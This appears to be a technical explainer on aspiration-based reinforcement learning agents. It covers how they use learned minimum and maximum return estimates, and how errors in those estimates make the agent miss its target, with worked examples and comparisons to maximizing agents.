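# Estimation error in learned ranges of achievable return and its effect on aspiration-based agents

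## How does an aspiration-based agent use the range of returns it can achieve?

An aspiration-based agent tries to make the average of some measured quantity equal a value its user has chosen. For example, a household robot with a target of 21 apples a week should bring home 21 on average. The agent keeps track of the lowest and highest totals it could still reach, and it chooses actions whose ranges lie around the target. In a small problem with known rules, it can compute those ranges exactly and can then be proven to meet the target on average. In a large problem, a neural network has to estimate the ranges, and the estimates contain errors.

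Most reinforcement learning trains agents to maximize their total reward. But a reward is usually only a stand-in for what people want, and an agent that maximizes it tends to exploit the difference, a pattern known as Goodhart's law. SatisfIA, a research project that Jobst Heitzig leads at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, gives its agents targets instead, because a target is usually easier to reach than a maximum and leaves the agent free to choose a safe way of reaching it.

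An aspiration-based agent aims for a return equal to its target, such as exactly 21 apples. A satisficer, which looks for an option that is good enough, would aim for at least 21 apples, and buying every apple in town would meet that goal. In *Aspiration-based Q-learning*, Clément Dumas cites Stuart Armstrong's objection that a self-improving satisficer could very easily reach its goal by turning itself into a maximizer.

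### States, policies and values

The usual model for such problems is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability P(s′ | s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′, and a reward r(s, a, s′) for each transition. The next state depends only on the present state and action. A policy gives the probability π(a | s) of each action in each state. An episode runs from a start state to a terminal state, and the return is the sum of the rewards along the way. Many authors also multiply later rewards by a discount factor γ for each step of delay, but the basic theory of aspiration-based agents omits it because its episodes always end.

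Under a given policy π, every state has a value V^π(s), the expected return from there on. Every action has a Q-value Q^π(s, a), the expected return after taking a in s and then following π. The Bellman equations connect the two:

Q^π(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · [ r(s, a, s′) + V^π(s′) ]

V^π(s) = Σ π(a | s) · Q^π(s, a)

The sum in the first line runs over next states and the sum in the second over actions. An action's value is its expected reward plus the expected value of the next state, and a state's value is the average of its actions' values. If the process has finitely many states and never returns to an earlier one, one can solve the equations backwards from the end. Terminal states have value 0, which determines the values of the states just before them, and so on back to the start.

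*Aspiration-based designs 2. Formal framework, basic algorithm* (Heitzig, Dima and Fischer, 2024) uses "Delta" and "Total" instead of "reward" and "return" because a larger number need not be better. The metric could be a client's body mass or the global mean temperature, for example. The change of terms does not affect the mathematics.

The miss is the agent's expected return minus its target, so an overshoot is positive and a shortfall negative. Because the miss depends only on the average, an agent with a target of 2.5 apples that sometimes collects none and sometimes three can still have a miss of zero. *Hybrid Sequence Modeling and Reinforced Verification for Controllable Target-Conditioned Decision Making* (2025) likewise measures error as the gap in expected value caused by the choice of action, and excludes the luck of a single run.

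### The feasible-return interval

From every state there is a lowest and a highest expected return that any policy can achieve, V−(s) and V+(s). Likewise there is a lowest and a highest expected return after a particular action, Q−(s, a) and Q+(s, a). Two sets of Bellman equations determine them, one for an imaginary policy that always maximizes and one for an imaginary policy that always minimizes:

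Q+(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · [ r(s, a, s′) + V+(s′) ],  V+(s) = max over a of Q+(s, a)

Q−(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · [ r(s, a, s′) + V−(s′) ],  V−(s) = min over a of Q−(s, a)

In terminal states both V+ and V− are 0. The interval from V−(s) to V+(s) is the state's feasible-return interval, and the interval from Q−(s, a) to Q+(s, a) is the action's. The agent uses the values of the two imaginary policies as bounds on the return it can still achieve, but normally follows neither policy.

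An agent can achieve any expected return between the lowest and highest achievable from the start state. Heitzig, Dima and Fischer prove this with a deliberately crude policy. Let p be the target's relative position in this interval, with 0 at the bottom and 1 at the top. The agent tosses a biased coin once before the episode begins, then maximizes return throughout with probability p and minimizes it throughout otherwise. Its expected return equals the target. Since no policy has an expected return outside the interval, a target is achievable if and only if it lies in the interval.

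This behavior can be terrible. An agent asked to restore the pre-industrial climate, with global mean temperature as its metric, might choose at random between causing an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect, because the temperature would be right on average.

### Why a fixed relative position does not work

A milder idea is to spread the compromise over the whole episode and aim, at every step, for the same relative position λ between the worst and the best available action. Dumas (2023), in *Satisficing Reinforcement learning*, studied agents of this kind under the name "local relative aspiration". At each step the agent mixes its actions so that their average Q-value is

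min Q(s, a) + λ · ( max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a) )

where Q is the value of an action if the agent goes on behaving in the same way afterwards. With λ = 1 the agent maximizes and with λ = 0 it minimizes, so one might hope that λ = ½ gives a return halfway between. It does if actions affect only the reward and never the next state. A multi-armed bandit, a row of slot machines that the agent plays for a number of rounds, is the standard example, and there the expected return rises in a straight line with λ.

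Expected return is no longer linear in λ when an action changes what is available later. In Dumas's example, the agent has to go through a first state to reach a second one, where its actions are worth between 0 and 20 and it therefore averages 20λ. In the first state it chooses between going on, which is worth 20λ, and an alternative worth nothing, so it goes on with probability λ. Its expected return is then 20λ², which for λ = ½ is 5, a quarter of the maximum. A user who wants 10 would have to set λ to about 0.71, and could know this only by working through the particular environment. For a chain of ten such choices the expected return is 20λ¹⁰, which is only about 7 even at λ = 0.9.

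This is because the range in the first state already accounts for the agent applying the same λ one step later, which lowers the range's upper end from 20 to 20λ. Dumas's experiments with neural networks are consistent with this explanation. The return was linear in λ in a repeated bandit and looked quadratic in a small boat-racing game.

Heitzig, Dima and Fischer face a similar obstacle with an agent that chooses between the highest and the lowest action with one fixed probability at every step. By continuity, some probability must give the right return, but it is unclear how to compute that probability. The solution is for the agent to carry the target itself through the episode and compute a new relative position after each action.

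### One step of the algorithm

τ(s) denotes the target in state s. In the start state, the user sets the target, which must lie in the feasible-return interval.

The agent begins by giving each available action a target of its own, τ(s, a). If τ(s) lies inside the action's interval, the action target is simply τ(s). If the whole interval lies above τ(s), the action target is the interval's lower end, and if the whole interval lies below, its upper end:

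τ(s, a) = min{ max{ τ(s), Q−(s, a) }, Q+(s, a) }

In the bracketing step, the agent picks two candidates, a− and a+, such that τ(s, a−) ≤ τ(s) ≤ τ(s, a+). A suitable pair always exists, because the highest Q+ among the actions is at least τ(s) and the lowest Q− is at most τ(s). The agent can choose among suitable pairs at random or prefer actions with few side effects, and the guarantee holds either way. *Aspiration-based, non-maximizing AI agent designs*, a summary of the project's work, describes the gain as a wider choice of policies, since typically only one policy, or a few nearly equivalent ones, maximizes a given function, while a much larger set makes the expected return equal to a given number.

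The agent then plays a+ with probability

p = ( τ(s) − τ(s, a−) ) / ( τ(s, a+) − τ(s, a−) )

and a− otherwise, so that the average of the two action targets is exactly τ(s). If both action targets coincide, any probability will do, and the convention is ½.

What remains is to carry the target over to the state s′ in which the agent finds itself. The agent computes where the action target lay in the action's interval and puts the new target at the same relative position in the interval of the new state:

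λ = ( τ(s, a) − Q−(s, a) ) / ( Q+(s, a) − Q−(s, a) )

τ(s′) = V−(s′) + λ · ( V+(s′) − V−(s′) )

This procedure is called rescaling. Unlike the fixed λ of the previous section, the λ here varies from step to step and is relative to the true extremes. The formulas account for the reward just received only implicitly, because Q−(s, a) and Q+(s, a) include the expected reward of the step, while V−(s′) and V+(s′) no longer do. The agent must also remember its current target, since it may act differently in the same state under a target of 3 than under a target of 5.

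In the earlier step, Heitzig, Dima and Fischer chose to leave τ(s) unchanged wherever it fits in an action's interval, instead of rescaling it from the state's interval into the action's in that step as well. Their example is an agent that can buy zero or one apple a day for two days and should end up with one. On the first day, the state's interval is 0 to 2 and the target is 1, the midpoint. Rescaling would give buying nothing (interval 0 to 1) a target of 0.5 and buying one (interval 1 to 2) a target of 1.5, so the agent would toss a coin each day and end up with 0, 1 or 2 apples with probabilities ¼, ½ and ¼. If the agent instead keeps the target at 1 for both actions, its new target is 0 after buying an apple and 1 after buying none, so it always ends up with exactly one.

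### The apple-shopping example

The main worked example in Heitzig, Dima and Fischer is also about apples. A household eats 21 a week and likes to keep about 5 in reserve, so when it has x apples left, it sends its robot to get 21 + (5 − x) more. Because the errand recurs every week, it is enough for the robot to bring back this number on average, provided that single trips do not vary too much.

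The calculation uses smaller numbers. The robot starts at home and can stay there, walk to the market, or take the bus. Walking always works. The bus reaches the market in time with probability 2/3; otherwise the robot comes home with nothing. At the market it buys one or two packs of three apples. The feasible-return interval is therefore 3 to 6 from the market and 0 to 6 from home. Suppose the target is 2.5.

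| Action at home | Feasible-return interval | Action target for τ = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Walk | 3 to 6 | 3 |
| Bus | 2 to 4 | 2.5 |
| Stay | 0 to 0 | 0 |

The interval of the bus is two thirds of the market's interval, because a third of the trips fail.

Suppose the robot picks staying and walking as its two candidates. It walks with probability p = 2.5 / 3 = 5/6, in which case it arrives with a target of 3 and buys one pack. Otherwise it stays at home. The average return is 5/6 × 3 = 2.5. The original target of 2.5 lies outside both candidates' intervals, and after either choice the robot's new target is at an end of the chosen candidate's interval. If it walks, it behaves like a minimizer for the rest of the episode. This matters in a longer task because the design is supposed to avoid extreme behaviour.

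If the robot considers the bus, the target lies inside that action's interval, so the robot takes the bus for certain. The target's relative position in the interval is λ = (2.5 − 2) / (4 − 2) = ¼. If the bus arrives in time, the new target is 3 + ¼ × (6 − 3) = 3.75. If it does not, the interval and the target both shrink to 0. The average target is 2/3 × 3.75 + 1/3 × 0 = 2.5. At the market, 3.75 lies between the returns from one pack and two, so the robot buys two packs with probability ¼ and one pack otherwise. It brings home nothing in a third of cases, three apples in half and six in a sixth. The policy of walking or staying gives three apples in five sixths of cases and none in the rest. Both policies have a miss of zero, but the bus policy has a much wider spread.

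If the target is 3.5, the intervals for walking and taking the bus both contain it, so the robot may choose between them at random with any probabilities. If it walks, it keeps the target of 3.5. If it takes the bus, λ is ¾, and its target becomes 5.25 if it reaches the market.

In the bus example, rescaling raises the robot's target at the market from 2.5 to 3.75 because the bus sometimes fails. A more obvious method, the subtractive update, subtracts the reward just received from the target and aims for what is left. The bus ride itself brings no apples, so under this method the robot would arrive at the market still aiming for 2.5. The market sells no fewer than three apples at a time, so the robot would buy one pack and average 2/3 × 3 = 2, which is 0.5 below its target. Dumas gives an example of the opposite error, in which an agent with a target of 10 receives 15 on one of its two branches,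 cannot give the surplus back, and averages 12.5.

### The theorem, and where it needs exact endpoints

Heitzig, Dima and Fischer prove that the algorithm makes the expected return equal the target, whichever candidates the agent picks along the way, if two conditions hold. The target must lie in the feasible-return interval of the start state, and the agent's world model must predict the transitions correctly. They assume a finite process without cycles, and they expect the idea of the proof to carry over to more general settings with some technical work.

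The proof goes backwards from the end of the episode. In a terminal state the interval is the single point 0, the target is 0 and the remaining return is 0. Now take an earlier state and suppose that the claim already holds for all later ones. Two things need showing. If each action delivers its action target on average, then the state delivers its own target, and this is immediate, because the agent chose p to make the average of the two action targets equal to τ(s). It is harder to see that each action delivers its action target. The expected return after taking a in s is

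Σ P(s′ | s, a) · [ r(s, a, s′) + τ(s′) ]

= Σ P(s′ | s, a) · [ r(s, a, s′) + (1 − λ) · V−(s′) + λ · V+(s′) ]

= (1 − λ) · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · [ r(s, a, s′) + V−(s′) ] + λ · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · [ r(s, a, s′) + V+(s′) ]

= (1 − λ) · Q−(s, a) + λ · Q+(s, a)

= τ(s, a)

The first expression uses the assumption that each later state returns its own target. The second substitutes the rescaling rule. The third regroups the terms. This is possible because the agent fixed λ before it knew where the action would lead, so λ is the same for every next state. The last equality follows from the definition of λ.

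The step to the fourth expression replaces each of the two sums with a single number, Q−(s, a) or Q+(s, a), which is valid only if the Bellman equations for both endpoints hold exactly. A neural network's estimates need not satisfy these equations. Its estimate of Q+(s, a) may well differ from the expected reward plus its own estimate of V+ in the next states, and the same is true of the lower endpoint. These differences enter the expected return with weight λ for the upper endpoint and 1 − λ for the lower one. Estimation error also matters at the last decision of an episode, where Q− and Q+ both equal the expected reward of the action. If the estimate of that reward is wrong, the agent mixes its two candidates in the wrong proportion.

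Whether targets are feasible also depends on the endpoints. With the true endpoints, λ lies between 0 and 1 and every new target falls inside the new state's interval, so some policy can achieve it. If the estimated interval extends beyond the true one, the agent can reach a state with a target that no policy achieves, and the backward argument then fails.

By contrast, the chain of equalities would still hold if V+ and V− were replaced by the values of two fixed, more moderate reference policies, since those values satisfy equations of the same form. The derivation never uses the fact that V+ is the largest possible value and V− the smallest.

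An ordinary maximizing agent is much less sensitive to estimation error. As Dumas points out, it only needs its action values to be in the right order, since it takes the action with the highest value. If every estimate in the apple example were halved, a maximizer would still walk to the market and buy two packs. The aspiration-based robot uses the same estimates to calculate p, λ and the next target, so it needs their sizes to be right.

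Heitzig, Dima and Fischer do not face this difficulty because their agent is a planner, which computes the four functions at the start of each episode from a world model that they assume to be good. The project began with learning agents. According to *Aspiration-based designs 1. Informal introduction*, Heitzig and Dumas first modified existing reinforcement learning methods, but soon met problems that had more to do with the learning algorithms than with the aspiration-based policies they wanted to study. Heitzig then switched to planning, which worked much better. In *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024) extend the method to several metrics at once, where the intervals become many-sided shapes. They write that reinforcement learning could in principle supply the values when the transition probabilities are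 unknown, and that preliminary experiments with a single metric are encouraging. Their guarantee, like the one above, assumes exact values.

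## How far does the agent miss its target when the range is wrong?

If a neural network estimates the ends of the range, the Bellman equations for them hold only approximately, and the proof that the agent meets its target fails at the step that relies on them. The resulting error at each time step is easy to calculate, and adding up these errors over an episode gives an exact formula for how far the agent misses its target. The formula follows from the algorithm by a short derivation and is not a published result, although a published theorem about ordinary value functions has the same structure.

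### What a single step adds

Let Q̂−(s, a), Q̂+(s, a), V̂−(s) and V̂+(s) be the estimated endpoints. The agent uses them just as it would use the true ones, so λ is now the target's relative position in an estimated interval. If later rewards carry a discount factor γ, the Bellman equations contain γV+ and γV− in place of V+ and V−. The endpoint residual is the expected one-step backup of an endpoint minus the estimate of that endpoint:

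δ+(s, a) = E[ r + γV̂+(s′) ] − Q̂+(s, a)

δ−(s, a) = E[ r + γV̂−(s′) ] − Q̂−(s, a)

The expectation is over possible rewards and next states. A residual of zero means the estimate for the action agrees with the estimates one step later, but both could still be far from the true extremes.

Now repeat the central step of the proof with estimates. After taking action a with action target τ(s, a), the agent receives a reward and sets itself a new target, and together these average

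E[ r + γτ(s′) ] = (1 − λ) · E[ r + γV̂−(s′) ] + λ · E[ r + γV̂+(s′) ]

= (1 − λ) · ( Q̂−(s, a) + δ−(s, a) ) + λ · ( Q̂+(s, a) + δ+(s, a) )

= τ(s, a) + (1 − λ) · δ−(s, a) + λ · δ+(s, a)

The last two terms are zero when the endpoints are exact. Otherwise, the step moves the expected return away from the target by a weighted average of the two residuals.

Suppose the network estimates that the apple-shopping robot can bring home at most 7 apples from the market, when the true maximum is 6, and all its other estimates are right. The robot has a target of 2.5 and takes the bus, whose interval is 2 to 4, so λ is ¼ as before. On arrival it rescales its target to 3 + ¼ × (7 − 3) = 4 instead of 3.75. It can meet a target of 4 at the market. The bus arrives in two thirds of cases, so the robot averages 2.67 apples and overshoots by 0.17. The formula gives the same overshoot, since the upper residual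 of the bus is 2/3 × 7 − 4 = 0.67, and a quarter of that is 0.17.

Clipping adds another term to the miss. If the target lies above the highest Q̂+ of any action or below the lowest Q̂−, no mixture of action targets can average to it, so the agent usually plays the action that comes closest, as in Dumas's algorithms. The clipping term c(s) is the average action target minus the state's target, and it is zero whenever the agent can bracket the target. In the apple example, a target of 3.8 puts λ at 0.9, so the robot arrives at the market with a target of 6.6, buys two packs and gets 6 apples. The residual contributes 0.9 × 0.67 = +0.6 to the miss and clipping contributes 2/3 × (−0.6) = −0.4, so the robot averages 4 apples, an overshoot of 0.2.

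*Hybrid Sequence Modeling and Reinforced Verification for Controllable Target-Conditioned Decision Making* divides the error of a single decision in a similar way. Its agent proposes candidate actions and uses a verifier to estimate their values. The bound on the agent's error depends on how well the candidates' values cover the target, which corresponds to clipping, and on the verifier's accuracy, which corresponds to the residuals.

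### The miss over a whole episode

The same calculation applies at every later step, until the agent reaches a terminal state. There the designer sets V̂− and V̂+ to 0, so the remaining target is 0 and so is the remaining return. If the agent also mixes its two candidates with exactly the probability p that the algorithm prescribes, the miss is

miss = E Σ γ^t · [ (1 − λ_t) · δ−(s_t, a_t) + λ_t · δ+(s_t, a_t) + c(s_t) ]

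where t counts the steps and the expectation is over the episodes that the agent itself produces.

Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?*, prove the corresponding identity for an ordinary value function. The error of an estimated value equals the discounted sum of the signed one-step errors (Bellman errors) along the policy's subsequent path. The miss formula applies the same identity to an aspiration-based agent's target, which is in effect a forecast of the agent's own return. The miss is the error of that forecast with the sign reversed.

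If no residual is larger than ε in absolute value and no clipping occurs, each step adds at most ε, because λ lies between 0 and 1. The miss is then at most

ε / (1 − γ)

or Hε in an undiscounted episode of H steps. With γ = 0.99, the factor 1/(1 − γ) is 100, so a guaranteed miss below 1 requires residuals below 0.01. Clipping can only enlarge the bound if the state estimates reach beyond the action estimates. If V̂+ exceeds the highest Q̂+ in a state by at most κ, and V̂− undercuts the lowest Q̂− by at most κ, the extra miss is at most γκ/(1 − γ), provided that the agent could bracket its initial target. An agent that computes V̂+ and V̂− directly as the maximum and minimum of its action estimates has κ = 0.

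One can also start from the distance between the estimates and the true endpoints. If every estimate, for states and for actions, lies within η of the truth, each residual is at most (1 + γ)η, since it compares two estimates and the later one counts with weight γ. The miss is then at most

(1 + γ)η / (1 − γ)

which is 199η at γ = 0.99. To guarantee a miss below 1, the endpoints would have to be accurate to about 0.005. In an undiscounted episode of H steps the corresponding bound is (2H − 1)η, because the last step has only one estimate that can be wrong.

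These bounds are worst cases. The last one is reached only if, at every step, the estimate for the chosen action is too low by η and the estimate for the next state is too high by η, or the reverse. A constant error causes a much smaller miss. Suppose that both endpoints are too high by the same amount b in every non-terminal state. Most residuals are then only −(1 − γ)b, and the sum over an episode of any length is exactly −b, as long as the target stays within range. The agent therefore falls short of its target by b.

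Because the two cases differ, the size of the residuals is a poor guide to the accuracy of the values. Fujimoto and colleagues make the same point about ordinary value functions. If the average absolute Bellman error is 1 and γ is 0.99, the average value error can be anywhere from about 0.5 to 100. They trained value functions on a million transitions collected by the policy under evaluation, and the method that minimized the Bellman error directly had the lowest Bellman error but not the lowest value error.

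To predict the miss, a designer would therefore need the signed residuals, weighted by λ and averaged over the states the agent visits. The training loss cannot be used for this, because it squares the residuals, which removes their signs, and is computed on the training data rather than on the states the agent visits.

How far the agent misses its target can depend heavily on which transitions are in the data. Fujimoto and colleagues describe a process with two states in which every reward is 0, and a dataset that contains only the transition from the first state to the second. A network can assign the value C to the first state and C/γ to the second. Its Bellman error on the data is then zero, but its value error on the first state is C, which can be arbitrarily large. If an aspiration-based agent learned its upper endpoint this way, it would accept a target of C and receive a return of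 0. The residuals that add up to −C would all belong to the second state, for which the network had no data.

Most published theory on hitting a requested return concerns return-conditioned policies, such as decision transformers. These sequence models learn from recorded behavior to predict which action goes with a given desired return, and they have no estimated range. *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number* (2026) restates a bound on how far such a policy's return strays from the request. The bound assumes that the desired return falls by exactly the reward received at each step (the subtractive update) and that the recorded behavior covers the requested return from every starting state. Training on limited data adds further error. *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) decomposes the gap between target and actual return for nearly deterministic environments.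 The main term has no systematic direction, grows with the square of the episode length and shrinks with the square root of the amount of data, while a second, small term is systematic. The error in both results depends on what the data cover, whereas an aspiration-based agent's miss depends on the residuals of its endpoints, and better coverage helps only to the extent that it reduces them.

### Bounds that are consistent but not extreme

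The miss formula does not contain the true extremes V+ and V−. The miss is zero whenever the residuals and the clipping terms are zero, which requires only two properties of the estimates.

The backup condition is that each action's endpoints equal their own one-step backups:

Q̂+(s, a) = E[ r + γV̂+(s′) ] and Q̂−(s, a) = E[ r + γV̂−(s′) ]

The containment condition is that each state's interval lies within the range that its actions span:

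V̂−(s) ≥ min over a of Q̂−(s, a) and V̂+(s) ≤ max over a of Q̂+(s, a), with V̂−(s) ≤ V̂+(s)

The backup condition removes the residuals. The containment condition removes the clipping terms by ensuring that the agent can bracket every target it later sets itself. The user's initial target must also lie within the range that the actions span in the start state.

Estimates that satisfy both conditions give inner intervals, which lie inside the true feasible-return intervals. At the last decision of an episode, the backup condition makes Q̂+ equal to the true expected reward, so by containment V̂+ cannot exceed the true maximum there. The same argument applies at each earlier step, back to the start.

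In the apple example, suppose the network estimates the market's upper endpoint as 4.5 apples instead of 6. This is what a robot would average if it bought one or two packs with equal probability. If the other estimates are consistent with this, the interval is 2 to 3 for the bus and 3 to 4.5 for walking. With a target of 2.5, the robot takes the bus with λ = ½ and arrives at the market with a target of 3 + ½ × 1.5 = 3.75, the same as with the true endpoints. It averages 2.5 apples even though one endpoint is 1.5 too low. However, the interval from home is now 0 to 4.5, so the robot would turn down a target of 5. By contrast, the estimate of 7 was only 1 too high, but it caused a miss because it was inconsistent with the estimates around it.

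Dumas proved in the appendix to his report that rescaling preserves the target on average for any pair of functions V− and V+ that enclose the action values, and he proposed using such functions as "safety bounds". His proof assumes that in each state the agent can find a mixture of actions whose average value equals the target, and containment guarantees that such a mixture exists.

Dima and colleagues state both conditions in a more general form, for several metrics at once. Each state's set of returns must lie within what mixtures of its actions' sets can reach, and each action's set must lie within the expected reward plus the sets of the next states. The condition on actions requires only inclusion, so it guarantees that there is some way to pass the target on to the next states, but the rescaling formula needs equality. Dima and colleagues obtain equality by building their sets from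 the values of fixed reference policies, which satisfy Bellman equations exactly. Their algorithm then meets any aspiration that overlaps the set of returns these policies span in the start state.

### A decision with three actions

A single decision shows which way common errors push the result. Suppose an agent chooses once among three actions with true rewards of 0, 5 and 10. The episode then ends, so Q̂− and Q̂+ are equal for each action and λ has no effect. The agent randomizes between two actions so that the average estimated reward equals the target.

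| Estimated rewards | Target | Achieved average | Miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1, 5, 11 | 9 | 8.33 | −0.67 |
| −1, 5, 11 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| −1, 5, 11 | 1 | 1.67 | +0.67 |
| −1, 5, 11 | 10.5 | 9.58 | −0.92 |
| 1, 5, 9 | 8 | 8.75 | +0.75 |
| 1, 5, 9 | 2 | 1.25 | −0.75 |

For example, if an agent estimates that its three actions return −1, 5 and 11 and its target is 9, it plays the best action with probability (9 − 5) / (11 − 5) = 2/3 and the middle one otherwise. It expects a return of 9, but the true returns of these two actions are 10 and 5, so it gets 2/3 × 10 + 1/3 × 5 = 8.33 on average. It also accepts a target of 10.5, which is within its estimated range but which no policy can achieve.

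If the estimated range is too wide at both ends, the results are squeezed toward the middle, so the agent falls short of high targets and overshoots low ones. If the range is too narrow, the results spread outward. With estimates of 1, 5 and 9, the agent also rejects an achievable target of 9.5. If it clipped the target to 9 instead, it would play the best action and get 10.

The same pattern holds for an action with a longer future. If its endpoints are too far out by b on each side and the next state's estimates are right, the residuals are δ− = b and δ+ = −b, and the step adds

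(1 − λ)b − λb = (1 − 2λ)b

to the miss. The sum is zero for a target in the middle of the interval and reaches b in size at either end. Inward errors reverse the sign. If the estimates are too wide by b in every non-terminal state and not just in one place, the miss is a weighted average of (1 − 2λ)b over the steps of the episode, so it never exceeds b.

When the estimates are wrong, the agent's average return also depends on which suitable pair of candidates it mixes. Suppose the estimates are −1, 6 and 11, so that the middle action's estimate is wrong as well. With a target of 9, mixing the middle and best actions yields 8 on average, while mixing the worst and best yields 8.33. A rule that prefers actions with few side effects would then also change the average return.

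### Narrow and crossed intervals

To compute λ, the agent divides by the width of an action's estimated interval, so an endpoint error of size e in an interval of width w can shift λ by about e/w. If the interval is narrow, even a small error can change λ completely.

An action might lead to a return of exactly 5 in 98 cases out of 100, and otherwise to a state in which the agent can collect anything from 0 to 10. The action's interval is then 4.9 to 5.1. A target of 5 lies halfway along this interval, so λ is ½ and the agent aims for 5 in the rare state. If the network puts the lower endpoint at 5.0 instead of 4.9, λ drops to 0 and the agent aims for 0 in that state. The miss is only −0.1 because the state is rare, but when the agent does reach it, it now aims for the lowest possible return instead of the middle of the range.

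A narrow interval makes the targets in individual next states unreliable, but it generally does not make the expected miss large as long as the residuals are small. The intervals of the next states must then also be narrow on average, so a wrong λ shifts the average target only slightly.

Separately trained endpoints can also cross, so that Q̂− lies above Q̂+. This is likely wherever the true interval is narrower than the errors. At the last decision of an episode the true width is zero, so two independent estimates with errors of the same kind would cross about half the time. That crossing is harmless for rescaling because the next state is terminal, but an earlier one can determine what the agent does next. The rule for action targets, min{ max{ τ, Q̂− }, Q̂+ }, then returns Q̂+ for every target, which corresponds to λ = 1. The agent carries the highest possible target into the next state,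 whatever its user asked for. If the rule were written in the other order, as max{ min{ τ, Q̂+ }, Q̂− }, λ would be 0 and the agent would aim for the minimum.

Dumas's original learning algorithm is more exposed to this problem. It trains a third network to estimate the value Q̂ of the agent's own policy and computes λ as the relative position of Q̂ between Q̂− and Q̂+, but it doesn't ensure that Q̂ lies between them. If the endpoints are 4.9 and 5.1 and the third network returns 5.5, λ is 3, and in a next state with a range of 0 to 10 the new target would be 30. The residuals then contribute to the miss with weights −2 and 3, so two residuals of size ε with opposite signs can add 5ε in one step, and the bound ε/(1 − γ) no longer holds. Clipping λ to 1 changes the weights to 0 and 1 but discards the 0.4 by which Q̂ exceeded the upper endpoint.

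### How much error would a maximizer tolerate?

A maximizer only has to rank its actions correctly, but rescaling also depends on the sizes of the action values. We can use the theory of maximizing agents to work out how large this difference is, and the answer depends on what we compare.

In the worst case there is hardly any difference. Singh and Yee (1994), in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, considered an agent that always takes the action that looks best according to estimated values. They proved that if every state value is within η of the truth, the agent's return falls short of the best possible return by at most

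2γη / (1 − γ)

For errors in action values, the bound is 2η/(1 − γ). In the state with the largest loss, the agent picks a worse action only if the errors made it look at least as good as the best one, so it loses at most 2γη at that step. The remaining loss is at most γ times the largest loss, and solving for the largest loss gives the bound. *On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2026) extends the result to agents that maximize a risk-adjusted value instead of a plain average. At γ = 0.99, the guarantees are 198η and 200η for a maximizer and 199η for an aspiration-based agent.

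The two kinds of agent respond differently to small errors. In *Action-Gap Phenomenon in Reinforcement Learning*, Farahmand set out to explain why agents often perform almost perfectly while their value estimates are still far off. The explanation depends on the action gap, the difference in true value between the best action and the next best one. Once the errors in a state are smaller than half the gap, the agent picks the best action there, and reducing the errors further doesn't change its choice. If the gap is tiny, the agent may pick the wrong action, but it loses little value by doing so.

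In the example with rewards of 0, 5 and 10, the best action beats the next best by 5, so a maximizer loses nothing as long as each estimate is off by less than 2.5. Suppose the estimates are 2, 7 and 8. The maximizer still plays the third action and gets 10. An aspiration-based agent with a target of 7 plays the middle action and gets 5, while one with a target of 8 plays the third action and gets 10, so raising the target by 1 raises the return by 5.

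Farahmand also showed that, for problems with two actions, the loss is at most proportional to the error raised to the power 1 + ζ, where ζ is larger when small action gaps are rarer. In a simulated random walk along a chain of 500 states, the loss fell roughly as the error to the power 1.85, so an error ten times smaller meant a loss about 70 times smaller.

*Fast Convergence of Policy Regret in Learning Stochastic Optimal Control* (2026) gives a related bound that depends on how quickly the true value falls with distance from the best action. If the value falls quadratically with coefficient g, and the estimation error changes with distance at a rate of at most Λ, the maximizer loses at most Λ²/g in one decision, so halving Λ cuts the bound to a quarter.

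An aspiration-based agent's miss shrinks only in proportion to the error. If the best of the three actions looks better by b than it is, and the worst looks worse by b, a target of 9 produces a miss of −4b/(5 + b). That is −0.67 for b = 1 and −0.08 for b = 0.1, and it reaches zero only when b does. The true value is flat around a maximum, so a slightly wrong choice there loses very little value, but it isn't flat around a target in the middle of the range.

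van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2016) point out in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* that values which are all too high by the same amount b do not change a maximizer's policy, because the order of the actions stays the same. The same error makes an aspiration-based agent fall short of its target by exactly b. If its estimates are half the true values, it collects twice its target. Errors can only reduce a maximizer's return, but they can make an aspiration-based agent miss its target in either direction.

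The comparison favors the aspiration-based agent when both bounds are stated in terms of residuals. *Upper bounds on policy loss* (2023) bounds the maximizer's loss by 2γ/(1 − γ)² times the largest residual. At γ = 0.99 this factor is 19,800, while the factor for the miss is 100. Singh and Yee mention that tighter bounds of this type exist, so the ratio overstates the difference. The two quantities also measure different things. The miss depends on whether the agent's forecast of its own return comes true, which the residuals along its own path determine. The maximizer's loss is relative to the best policy, which may involve actions that the agent never takes. An aspiration-based agent can have a miss of zero and still have turned down achievable targets.

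Methods that make maximizers more robust can therefore be wrong for an agent with a target. In *Increasing the Action Gap*, Bellemare, Ostrovski and colleagues (2015) changed the learning rule to lower the values of all actions except the best, which widens the gap and protects the choice of the best action from errors. In one example, an agent can repeatedly eat a cake that is slightly harmful in the long run. The true value of eating it is −ε, but the modified rule gives −ε/(1 − γ/2), which is nearly −2ε when γ is close to 1. On 60 Atari games, changing only the learning rule in this way produced agents that played significantly better than the original. Bellemare and colleagues also proved that rules of this kind can preserve the best policy even if the values of the other actions never converge. An aspiration-based agent regularly plays those other actions, and if it relied on the lowered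 values, it would receive more than it expected and overshoot its target.

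## Why do learned minimum and maximum values go wrong?

How far an aspiration-based agent misses its target depends on the size and sign of the errors in its learned minimum and maximum, and the signs are partly predictable. The usual learning method pushes the estimated maximum up and the estimated minimum down. Gaps in the training data and slow learning from initial values near zero also cause errors, which can have the opposite sign.

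### The maximum of noisy estimates

Q-learning is the standard way to learn the values of a maximizing policy from experience. After taking action a in state s, receiving reward r and arriving in state s′, the learner moves its estimate Q̂+(s, a) part of the way toward a training target:

r + γ · max over a′ of Q̂+(s′, a′)

This is the Bellman equation for Q+, except that a single observed transition replaces the average over next states and the learner's own estimate replaces the true value of the next state. The second substitution is called bootstrapping. The rule for Q− is the same, with a minimum in place of the maximum.

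The luck in single transitions averages out over many updates, but the maximum causes a lasting error. Suppose a state has ten actions that are all truly worth 5, and the estimates scatter around 5. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the ten is nearly always above 5, and Q-learning takes that one as the value of the state. In general, the average of the maximum is at least as large as the maximum of the averages:

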